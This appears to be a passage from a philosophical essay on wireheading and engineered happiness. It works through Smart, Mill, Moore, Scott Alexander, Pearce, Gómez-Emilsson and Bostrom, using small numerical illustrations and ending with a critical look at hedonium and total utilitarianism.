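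Experiments give some support to Smart's claim about the word "happy". In *The Good in Happiness* (2014), Phillips, Nyholm and Liao told students about a doctor who was sometimes pleased and sometimes upset by his work but always found it important and fulfilling. The students rated their agreement that he was happy on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.63 among those who read that he worked in a Red Cross hospital and 3.54 among those who read that he worked in a Nazi death camp. Students who read the death camp version may have assumed that the doctor was secretly tormented, so the researchers gave 71 other students a single story about a gay man with a religious upbringing and a new boyfriend. Those who thought his lifestyle immoral agreed less that he was happy (3.83 against 5.02), although they did not think he was significantly more distressed.

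However, Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that about two thirds of their participants ignored everything outside a person's mind when deciding whether the person was happy. External conditions had more effect on whether participants thought the person was "doing well" or had a "good life". These findings don't test Smart's view directly, because a speaker could disapprove of a state of mind as well as of circumstances. But they suggest that most people could call the electrode operator happy and still deny that he has a good life. The second claim is probably the better objection, since it avoids an argument about the word "happy".

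Smart also explains how distaste can mislead. He imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who wrongly believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted. Most people find this revolting. Smart thinks such a universe is better than one in which the same being grieves over the imagined tortures, because the sadist has nobody to harm. He compares our revulsion to that of someone who can't stand cheese because he got an electric shock whenever he tasted it as a child. Real sadists nearly always do harm, so we come to loathe their pleasure in itself.

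The same may be true of the dingy room. Heroin usually comes with illness, poverty and neglected children, and anyone who has seen this has good reason to recoil from a person lying drugged on a mattress. Alexander's wireheads have none of these problems, but readers may still recoil because the scene looks the same.

### One change at a time

To see whether the contempt rests on anything more than this, we can turn the first picture into the second in small steps.

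If workmen carried a wirehead from a room with peeling walls to a throne in a sunlit hall, without interrupting the current, she wouldn't notice. A hedonist would see no improvement in her life, because she would feel the same. A desire theorist would see none either, unless she had wanted a throne. Some objective-list theorists count the appreciation of beauty as a good, but she wouldn't be appreciating anything. None of these theories supports thinking better of her life after the move.

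Yet scenery alone can't explain the contempt. Few people look down on a hermit who sits in a damp cave, eats scraps and feels great joy in contemplating God, even if they don't believe in God. A golden throne would do little to reduce their contempt for an emperor slumped on it, so full of opium that he no longer recognizes his children. If dingy surroundings caused the contempt, people would look down on the hermit more than the emperor.

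Alexander never says that the lotus gods meditated. They may simply have changed a setting in their own minds, as the wireheads did. But readers may assume that the gods reached their calm through years of effort, as the Buddha did in the traditional story.

The next case is a wirehead who feels the same pleasure but no craving. Hedonists will welcome the change if the craving was unpleasant. Desire theorists have surprisingly little reason to favor it. A wirehead whose supply never fails always gets the hit she wants, so she has no more unsatisfied desires than a god who wants nothing. Smart points out that a stone has no unsatisfied desires either, because it has no desires at all. He thinks pleasure requires some satisfied desires, and the wirehead has plenty. Anyone who still thinks the calm being is better off probably values self-command for its own sake, which makes them an objective-list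 theorist.

The next change is to let her understand the universe. Alexander's wireheads may already know as much as the lotus gods, since they belong to the same all-powerful species, but they use almost none of that knowledge. An encyclopedia she never opened would hardly improve her life. If she began to watch stars form, and understood what she saw, many people would think much better of her. This is probably the largest single shift in opinion between the two pictures. A strict hedonist can't account for it, because the wirehead feels no better than before, but an objective-list theorist can, because nearly every such list includes knowledge.

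The lotus gods also take joy in their own perfection, and they are right that they are perfect, whereas a drug high isn't about anything. Nozick would approve of the gods' joy because it rests on facts, and so would Feldman, a hedonist who gives extra weight to pleasures taken in what is true. But Alexander doesn't say what would happen if a god found a mistake in its own reasoning. If its joy faltered, the joy would depend on the facts and wouldn't be wireheading in the strict sense. If it stayed just as joyful, it would be like the mathematician who feels triumphant about a false theorem.

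The last change puts one frightened child back into the universe. The lotus gods know exactly where she is and how she feels, and could save her without effort, but they calmly accept her fate. They now seem worse than the wirehead in the dingy room, who hasn't noticed the child, because the knowledge that had counted in their favour now counts against them. This judgement is about what the gods owe the child, not how well their own lives are going, so a hedonist who counts everyone's happiness can share it.

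Alexander avoids this problem for the lotus gods by saying that suffering and death are gone, but he doesn't say this about the wireheads. Their society is equally advanced, so presumably nobody there needs help either. Readers who picture a dingy room may still imagine someone neglected outside the door. Once they know that nobody is being neglected, they have one less reason to prefer the gods.

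People who respond to several of these changes aren't necessarily confused. Masur, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, found that laypeople treat happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions as parts of well-being. Someone with this mixed view can have good reasons to prefer the lotus gods but be unable to name them, because none of the three theories includes all of those reasons.

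### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, tried to explain the value of understanding without abandoning hedonism, which critics had called a doctrine fit only for pigs. In *Utilitarianism*, he repeats the reply given by followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, that the critics themselves insult human beings by assuming they are capable only of a pig's pleasures. A defender of wireheading could say much the same to anyone who assumes that induced happiness has to feel like a drug.

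Mill holds that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counts one pleasure as higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. He is sure that such judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brings more discontent, and he explains this mainly by a sense of dignity. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

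On this view, the lotus gods have a high pleasure if their joy comes from contemplation. A wirehead who watches the stars while the current supplies her pleasure still has a low one, because it doesn't come from using her mind.

Smart uses a little algebra to compare Mill with G. E. Moore, who thought that an experience could be good without being pleasant. For Mill, the value of a state of mind is something like

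*x × y × z*

where *x* is how pleasant it is and the other letters stand for other qualities, such as how much it uses the intellect. For Moore it is more like

*(x + 1) × y × z*

so that some value remains when *x* is zero. Smart calls this a very rough analogy. Bentham, for whom only the amount of pleasure matters, needs only *x*. With invented numbers, and *z* set at 1, the results are these:

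| State of mind | Pleasantness (*x*) | Understanding (*y*) | Bentham | Mill | Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirehead who uses none of her knowledge | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Lotus god | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| All-knowing being that feels nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For Bentham, the wirehead and the lotus god are equally good, and Alexander's change of heart is a mistake. Mill and Moore both rank the god far higher, but they disagree about the being that understands everything and enjoys nothing, which is worthless to Mill but not to Moore.

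Mill's test is hard to carry out for wireheading, because a competent judge must have tried the wire and still be able to enjoy higher pleasures, such as understanding a mathematical proof. Mill compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that easily dies of neglect, and he thinks that most people who sink into lower pleasures have already lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. That is plausible for a wirehead, but it lets him dismiss everyone who prefers the wire as unfit to judge, so no testimony could count against him. If nearly all former wireheads who still had their old tastes asked to go back, and craving was not the reason, he should admit that the wire gave the higher pleasure.

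Mill never expected anyone to face this choice. He writes that exalted pleasure lasts only moments, or at most hours or days with interruptions. The happiness he recommends is a mostly active life with few pains, many different pleasures and only moments of rapture. Its main ingredients are tranquillity and excitement, and he thinks a long spell of either makes people want the other. Neither of Alexander's futures resembles this life, since the wireheads never rest and the gods never do anything. Mill also says that a cultivated mind finds inexhaustible interest in nature, art and history, but he was thinking of minds that still had something to learn.

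### Would a trillion blissful minds be one person?

Alexander put perfect beings on lotus thrones again in *Answer to Job* (2015), a comic story about God and Job. Job asks why God didn't create a universe that was perfectly just and happy. God replies that he did, and that it is as nice as Job would expect. Job then asks why God made this one as well.

God's answer depends on a computational theory of identity, in which two minds carrying out the same computation are one mind. Two people who experience nothing but bliss are therefore one person, and a second copy of the perfect universe would contain nobody new. God wanted as much joy as possible, so he created every variation on the perfect universe. When he ran out, he created universes with a little evil, then universes with a lot of it, like Job's, as long as the people in them would have more happiness than suffering over their lives.

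This theory would give even a hedonist a reason to dislike uniform bliss. Suppose a trillion identical wireheads each enjoy 100 units of happiness. Ordinary counting gives 100 trillion units, but God's way of counting gives 100. A hedonist who agreed with God would want people to live different lives, because otherwise there would be fewer people to be happy. She could want this without believing that variety, art or knowledge was good in itself.

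The lotus gods may be harder to tell apart than the wireheads. A wirehead might keep private memories of a particular childhood, but every lotus god knows everything and responds to it in the same way. The perfect beings in the story have no bodies, and space and time don't exist for them, so it is hard to see what could distinguish one from another.

As a way out, Job asks whether God could have made a second perfect universe in which the sun was a cube, and God says that he did that too. But if so small a difference is enough, a wireheaded society could multiply its happiness by painting every room a different colour, provided that the wireheads noticed. It seems absurd that decoration would matter so much.

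Suffering is a more serious problem for the theory. If two people in exactly the same agony were really one person, rescuing one of them would achieve nothing, because that person would still be suffering. Hardly anyone would accept this, and someone who counts the agony twice has no obvious reason to count bliss only once. Alexander wrote this as a joke, not as a theory of identity, and he added a note saying that commenters had told him a Christian philosopher published the idea five years earlier.

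God also asks Job whether destroying every universe except the perfect one would make him happier, or would just kill him while the beings on their thrones carried on. Job doesn't know, because he can't tell whether any of those beings is him. People who are pretty okay with the lotus gods have the same difficulty, since the future they approve of may be good for somebody but not for them or anyone they know.

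### What rule does a wirehead break?

Alexander returned to wireheading in his 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*, a book in which Nick Bostrom asks how people would live if technology had solved every problem. They could wirehead safely, so at worst, anyone with nothing better to do could live in perfect bliss. Bostrom thinks this repels us because the nearest things we know, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. A good version might feel like a walk in the woods at sunrise with the joy of having just become a parent, and with as much sense of meaning as anyone wanted. This argument is much like Alexander's own move from the dingy room to the throne, and he doesn't object to it.

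He finds a different problem, which is that people might feel happy and full of meaning, and their feelings might still be "objectively wrong and contemptible". He writes that "Wireheading feels like cheating", and some people will want a way of life that doesn't.

Bostrom offers them a series of activities to suit increasingly strict ideas of cheating, but Alexander doubts that all of these would still have a point. Suppose a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift in a year. The medal would go to whoever followed the plan most closely, and a lifter who missed a session for his mother's funeral could not win. Alexander suggests that people who want real struggle might have to forget what they know. Someone could spend a century as Napoleon, starting with his birth in Corsica, with little or no memory of any other life.

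This is an odd remedy for cheating. A man who believed he was Napoleon would feel that his victories were hard-won, but a designer would have built the battles for him, and he would be wrong about who he was and what was at stake. If someone refuses the wire because its happiness is unearned, erasing her memory so that she feels she is earning it only replaces an induced feeling with an induced belief.

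Cheating requires an activity with rules, such as a sport, and a person who has taken it on. A climber who takes a helicopter to the top of Everest and says she climbed it is cheating. A doctor who takes the same helicopter to reach an injured climber is not, because she never set out to climb anything.

It is harder to find the rule that a wirehead breaks. Evolution doesn't supply one, or couples who use contraception would be cheats too.

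A rule that people have to earn their happiness doesn't seem to explain the contempt. Mill mentions opponents who asked, "What right hast thou to be happy?", and says that the essayist Thomas Carlyle then asked what right anyone had even to exist. But we don't accuse a baby who laughs at a spoon or a woman who was born cheerful of cheating, though neither has earned their happiness. The lotus gods haven't earned their bliss either, if machines did all the work.

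A wirehead does cheat other people if she leaves them her share of the work. In a world with no work left, she can't.

The most convincing candidate is a rule the mathematician has set for herself. She wanted a proof, and she took her pride as a sign that she had one. If a device gives her the pride without a proof, she is like a man who nudges his ball towards the hole while playing golf alone. He hurts nobody, but if he wanted to play well, he has defeated his own purpose. This would explain why wireheading feels like cheating to people who have projects of their own. It would also mean that someone who only ever wanted to feel good isn't cheating.

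Alexander's lotus gods have no suffering left to end and nothing left to discover, so their joy is more like a retired champion's than a cheat's. But his wireheads come from a society that has also run out of things to do, so they have cheated no more than the gods have. The main difference left is that the gods still pay attention to the universe. Anyone who despises the wireheads for not doing so has to explain why it matters when nothing in the universe needs them.

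## Can lasting bliss be designed to escape the objections?

The most serious defenders of engineered happiness agree with much of the case against wireheading. They don't want anyone to lie in a room feeling the same thing forever, and they have tried to design kinds of bliss that would still let people live their lives.

### Raising the whole scale

Pearce has campaigned to abolish suffering since publishing his online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, in 1995. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* he complains that people picture a happy future as either Huxley's soma or a rat pressing a lever, and he rejects both. Pearce thinks constant self-stimulation is incompatible with intelligence because it is uniformly rewarding. A mind that feels equally wonderful whatever it does can't tell from its feelings whether one thing is going better than another. He therefore wants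 information-sensitive well-being, which stays high but still rises and falls with events so that it can guide action.

In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, an interview by Raal (2025), Pearce places human feeling today on a scale from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral. He suggests that gene editing might one day produce people whose feelings range from +70 to +100, so that their worst moment would be better than our best. The figures are schematic, since nobody has a unit for pleasure, but we can use them to check whether such a mind could work.

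Suppose a gene therapist converts the mathematician's feelings by the rule

*new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling*

so that −10 becomes 70, 0 becomes 85 and +10 becomes 100. She then picks up a hot pan. Before the change, holding it would have felt like −8 and letting go like 0. Now holding it feels like 73 and letting go like 85. The gap has grown from 8 points to 12, so she has, if anything, more reason to let go.

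She can also learn from the burn. She expected 85 and got 73. If she moves her expectation halfway towards what happened, she will expect only 79 from a hot pan next time and will wait for it to cool. This kind of learning depends on the difference between what she expected and what she got, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to both.

Nor does the change make her reckless. Suppose she can take a short cut across a frozen lake, with one chance in ten of falling in, or walk round:

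| | Old feeling | New feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely (9 chances in 10) | 4 | 91 |
| Falls in and gets out (1 chance in 10) | −10 | 70 |
| Average for the lake | 2.6 | 88.9 |
| Walks round | 3 | 89.5 |

She walks round in both cases. If she might drown, she has even more reason to be careful than before, because she has a better life to lose. Pearce goes further and claims that people who were happy by nature couldn't even conceive of using a doomsday weapon. That seems too hopeful, because happiness would remove despair as a motive, but people could still use such a weapon out of ambition or carelessness.

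This arithmetic works only if the gaps between her feelings stay large. If her feelings ranged from 99 to 100, the burn would lower her mood by only 0.4 of a point, and she might not notice it among her mood's random changes. Pearce writes that the dips "need not be deep", but they would have to be deep enough to interrupt her. Nobody knows whether a feeling of 73 could do that, since by our standards it would be ecstasy.

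Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain, is a mixed example. Pearce told Joy (2025), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, that scientists should study people like her to find the pitfalls of being "innately but not uniformly happy". One such pitfall is that she burns herself without noticing. But she mostly lacks a pain signal, whereas Pearce wants to replace that signal rather than remove it.

Some people object that nobody can appreciate happiness without suffering to compare it with. Pearce replies that it would be absurd to tell someone with lifelong chronic pain that she isn't really suffering because she has never been happy. People who want contrast could still have it by moving between 70 and 100 on the hedonic scale.

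Grief is a harder case than burns. If the mathematician's brother died, her mood would fall to 70, so she would feel better at his funeral than anyone alive today feels at a wedding. It would still be the worst day of her life, and she would have done almost anything to prevent his death. Pearce could say that her grief does everything grief should do, since she misses her brother and travels to bury him. A critic could answer that grief is partly pain at a loss, and that a feeling more pleasant than any joy people feel today must be some other emotion. Many people would probably accept a mood of 70 after burning a hand but not after losing a brother.

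Pearce thinks such resistance is mostly status quo bias. He asks Raal's listeners to imagine meeting an alien civilization that lives entirely on gradients of bliss, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of us would urge the aliens to bring back suffering. He is surely right about that, but we can refuse to make happy strangers suffer without wanting to become like them, just as we can leave a neighbour's religion alone without wanting to join it.

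Like the woman who was born cheerful, Pearce's people are not wireheads, because their moods still respond to events. They would become more like wireheads as the differences between their moods shrank.

An adult could consent to the change, ideally after trying a drug with a similar but temporary effect. Pearce, however, regards drugs and electrodes as stopgaps and wants to edit genes before birth. A child can't consent to that, though she can't consent to inheriting a tendency to depression either. This is a good argument for sparing her misery, but a weaker one for giving her a range of feeling that her own parents couldn't understand.

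Pearce's wider plans make consent more of a problem. He told Joy that today's genomes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide submit to editing. When asked whether human minds had any place in the future, he said no and added that humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". In the same interview, he said that a higher set point needn't change anyone's values or relationships, but then called this the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience. His reassurance that people would remain themselves may therefore apply only to the first few edits.

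*Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* asks who would force people to suffer once suffering is optional, and by what right. That is a fair question to ask people who want to ban the edits, but not people who only decline them.

### A cycle of good states

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson willingly uses the word "wireheading", which Pearce avoids. His essay *Wireheading Done Right* divides pleasure into three kinds. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from a changed sense of the big picture, which people seek through philosophy, meditation or psychedelics.

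He worries that people will master one of these and get stuck in it. Even without tolerance, an endless supply of fast euphoria would be dangerous, because it reinforces whatever the person is doing. Methamphetamine users may spend tens of hours on one repetitive task, such as a video game. The drug also shrinks their sense of who they are, so a woman who normally saves for her retirement in 2059 may, when high, think of herself as someone who exists for the next three to nine hours. Too much slow euphoria makes people unproductive, and spiritual euphoria can leave them with bizarre beliefs.

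His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes another kind easier to reach. Fast euphoria leads to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, wake up full of zest and work at full capacity. In the afternoon they become wildly creative and explore states like those on psychedelics. At night they relax as deeply as if they had taken heroin, but without the harm.

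Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. fast euphoria would give Leona 95 points of happiness and spiritual euphoria would give her 75. Each hour she spends in fast euphoria lowers its value by 3 points and raises the value of spiritual euphoria by 3. At 12:20 p.m. both are worth 85, and after that she would be happier if she switched. She therefore has a reason to move from one high to another, whereas in an ordinary brain a high is followed by a low.

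Gómez-Emilsson has some evidence that moods lead into one another along regular paths. He analysed updates from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. "Hopeful" and "relieved" tended to come after depressed moods and before good ones. But people usually feel relieved because something has gone right, and a gene that made relief easier to feel wouldn't improve their circumstances. These data are therefore little evidence of whether an engineered cycle would work.

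Leona and Link are still wireheads, since their moods follow a daily rhythm rather than events. If Link's brother died at breakfast, the cycle as described would still send Link to work full of zest. The essay requires an accurate picture of the world, so Link would know about the death, but that needn't affect Link's mood. One reader of the essay doubted that anybody could reach slow euphoria at sundown amid noise, arguments and biting mosquitoes, unless they were too drugged to care. If such events could interrupt the cycle, it would be much closer to Pearce's design.

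The cycle deals with monotony and self-neglect, and Gómez-Emilsson also wants it to survive competition. He fears "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying. To compete with them, his wireheads would discover valuable new states of consciousness and sell the instructions for reaching them. This would work only while enough customers cared how they felt, because, as he admits, a society of pure replicators would have no use for the instructions.

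He wants people to be free to explore any known state and able to leave any state that traps them. That protects consent better than a permanent electrode, since Leona could change her mind. But she would be judging the cycle with a mind engineers designed never to feel bad, which might make her slow to see anything wrong with it. And if people like Leona did well at work, their colleagues might feel they needed the same operation to keep their jobs.

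### Adding to the bliss

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines machines doing everything better, so that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Alexander's *Book Review* treats safe bliss as the fallback there, but Bostrom rates it more highly than that. In *The path to utopia*, a podcast by Greenberg (2024), he says that raw pleasure may be the most important single good, and that critics might easily change their minds if they sampled it. (They might also change their minds because a wire had given them a craving.)

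He then adds other goods in layers, which he calls "five rings of defence" in a passage quoted by The Independent. The layer after pleasure is what he calls experience texture. People would feel wonderful and also take pleasure in contemplating beauty, truth or goodness, as some believers expect to do in heaven. This answers the objection that induced pleasure is crude or isn't about anything, and Mill might count it among the higher pleasures. If people exhausted the art they could appreciate, they could alter their taste to notice finer differences.

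They could also do things that never depended on novelty. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one she had a century earlier. The number is probably an allusion to Peer in *Permutation City*, whose tally of table legs is one lower. Nobody drinks tea to learn something, so Yudkowsky's complaint about Peer doesn't apply here, and at least some pleasures can be repeated endlessly without seeming pathetic.

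None of this gives people anything to achieve, so Bostrom adds artificial purposes. A golfer wants to get a ball into 18 holes, but only by hitting it with a club. The method is part of the goal, so no machine can reach it for her. This answers the objection that wireheads are passive, because she has to practise, she can fail, and her pride in a good round is justified.

For some people a purpose needs real danger. *Deep Utopia* briefly mentions zones without the usual protections, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Alexander likes this idea but points out that the dying climber might regret her choice and beg for help. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and wonders whether zones without one should be legal. Wireheading can raise the reverse problem, because someone who was wired against her will may now want to stay wired.

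The last layer is ties to other people and to traditions. If a man's sister wants him to write her wedding speech himself, and he cares what she wants, he has a real reason to write it even if a machine could produce a better one. Similarly, a family can't keep up a tradition of prayer by building robots to pray. Bostrom told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose something of value even if nobody noticed. This layer answers the objections that blissful people would be no use to anyone and that their happiness would have no connection with reality.

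However, people in Bostrom's world can also edit their own wishes. The sister could stop minding who wrote the speech, and her brother would then have nothing to do. Such ties give people a purpose only as long as they choose to keep those wishes.

Bostrom also hopes that people will come to notice subtler values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but invisible until the sun goes down. Concerns such as war, illness and rent may keep us from noticing such values now, but it is hard to judge how much they would add before anyone has lived by them.

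Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds a gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom concedes that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, lives in utopia would lack part of what makes a life meaningful, because people there could no longer produce anything of value. He says that other goods might make up for this, but never explains how to weigh them against the missing meaning. Without the right weights, we can't say which life is better. For example, if a life in utopia scores 95 for pleasure and 20 for meaning, and a good life today scores 60 and 70, today's life comes out ahead by 130 to 115 when the two count equally, but utopia comes out ahead by 210 to 190 when pleasure counts double.

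Bostrom also offers his own theory of meaning, on which loving and appreciating what is good can be enough to make a life meaningful. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rivals. The theory would suit people in utopia very well, which is a reason to want a fuller defence of it.

These people are wireheads if their bliss stays the same whatever happens, and Bostrom's layers leave open whether it does. A golfer who feels the same bliss whether she misses or sinks the putt is a wirehead, and golf does nothing for her happiness. She isn't one if a miss lowers her mood and a good round raises it. Bostrom's layers therefore need to be combined with something like Pearce's gradients. They also require more people's consent than a solitary wire does, because a man can't have a real tie to his sister unless she wants one too.

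### Filling the universe with hedonium

Unlike Pearce's gradients and Bostrom's layers, hedonium would leave no recognizable people in the future. Hardly anyone wants it, but a well-known moral theory seems to require it.

The theory is total hedonistic utilitarianism, which Pearce calls classical utilitarianism. It says that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, that everyone's counts equally, including that of beings who don't exist yet, and that the right action is the one that produces the largest total of pleasure minus pain. Suppose the universe contains *R* units of usable matter and energy. People get *p* units of pleasure from each, and hedonium would get *h*. If we turn a share *f* of the universe into hedonium,

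*total = R × [p + f(h − p)]*

If *h* is larger than *p*, the total keeps rising until *f* reaches 1 and no people are left, so the formula gives no reason to stop adding hedonium before then.

Pearce describes the result as a "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-copying probes spread hedonium through the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light. Because the theory counts future pleasure as much as present pleasure, utilitarians who believed it would have to start working towards the shockwave now, even though it may be thousands of years away.

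The conclusion depends on *h* being larger than *p*, and nobody knows how much pleasure any arrangement of matter could feel. The best arrangement might be a few enormous minds with rich and varied experiences, but under the theory we should still replace ourselves with them. Humanity would be safe from replacement only if lives like ours happened to be the most efficient source of pleasure. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because natural selection did not shape us to maximize pleasure.

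Some hedonists accept the result. *Precis of the Feeling of Value* holds that the felt quality of good and bad experiences gives the ideas of "good in itself" and "bad in itself" their meaning. If so, it is natural to conclude that pleasure is just as good in a cloud of hedonium as in a person. Pearce notes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lost their sense of self during it, and he asks why anyone would want something far better to stop if it could last forever. He also tells Raal that a disturbing moral theory may be true, just as quantum mechanics is true despite being deeply counterintuitive.

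The comparison with physics is weak because experiments support quantum mechanics, however strange it seems, while none support total hedonistic utilitarianism. Much of the support for that theory comes from judgements about cases, such as that it is better to relieve two people's pain than one's. The judgement that it would be wrong to turn everyone into hedonium is at least as firm.

Other people therefore take hedonium as a refutation of any theory which implies that the best thing we could do is destroy every person, friendship and work of art to make blissful matter. Pearce gives a similar example in which a genie offers to make one person's pleasure grow enormously fast while another's suffering grows more slowly. Under such a theory we should accept, since the pleasure outweighs the suffering. In both cases the theory treats people as containers for pleasure, but it seems more natural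 to think that pleasure matters because it is good for the people who feel it.

This refutes less than it may seem to. The mathematician could believe that pleasure is the only thing good for her without believing that anyone must fill the universe with it. She would be a hedonist about well-being but not a total utilitarian. She might think, for example, that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create new happy beings.

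Pearce avoids the conclusion in another way. As a negative utilitarian, he thinks ending suffering is all that matters morally, so he sees no duty to make hedonium. He still wants superhuman bliss because he counts even boredom and the faintest disappointment as suffering. But his view also has a disturbing consequence, since it seems to require him to press a switch that would end all suffering by ending all life. He admits to Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if one existed.

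He has also suggested a compromise, which appears in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum comments, and in his essay on utilitronium. People would live on gradients of bliss in one region, and hedonium would fill the rest of the universe. He expects most people to be as indifferent to this as they would be to converting a rock on the far side of the moon. A strict utilitarian would consider even a small refuge for people a terrible waste. Suppose there are 10²⁰ units of matter and energy, hedonium gets 100 units of pleasure from each, and people get 1. Leaving people only a billionth of the universe would still mean forgoing about ten trillion units of pleasure. In the same comments, Pearce says that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, he might regard AI researchers who held this theory as a severe danger to humanity.

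If hedonium has a mind at all, it is the extreme case of wireheading, because its pleasure responds to nothing. The theory that calls for hedonium gives consent no weight of its own. If a refusal would reduce total pleasure, the theory requires overruling it, unless doing so would cause enough pain to outweigh the gain. Pearce's compromise avoids this problem for people alive now, and lifeless matter can't refuse. But nobody knows whether the rest of the universe is uninhabited. A wave of probes moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it coming, so any beings in its path would have no chance to refuse.
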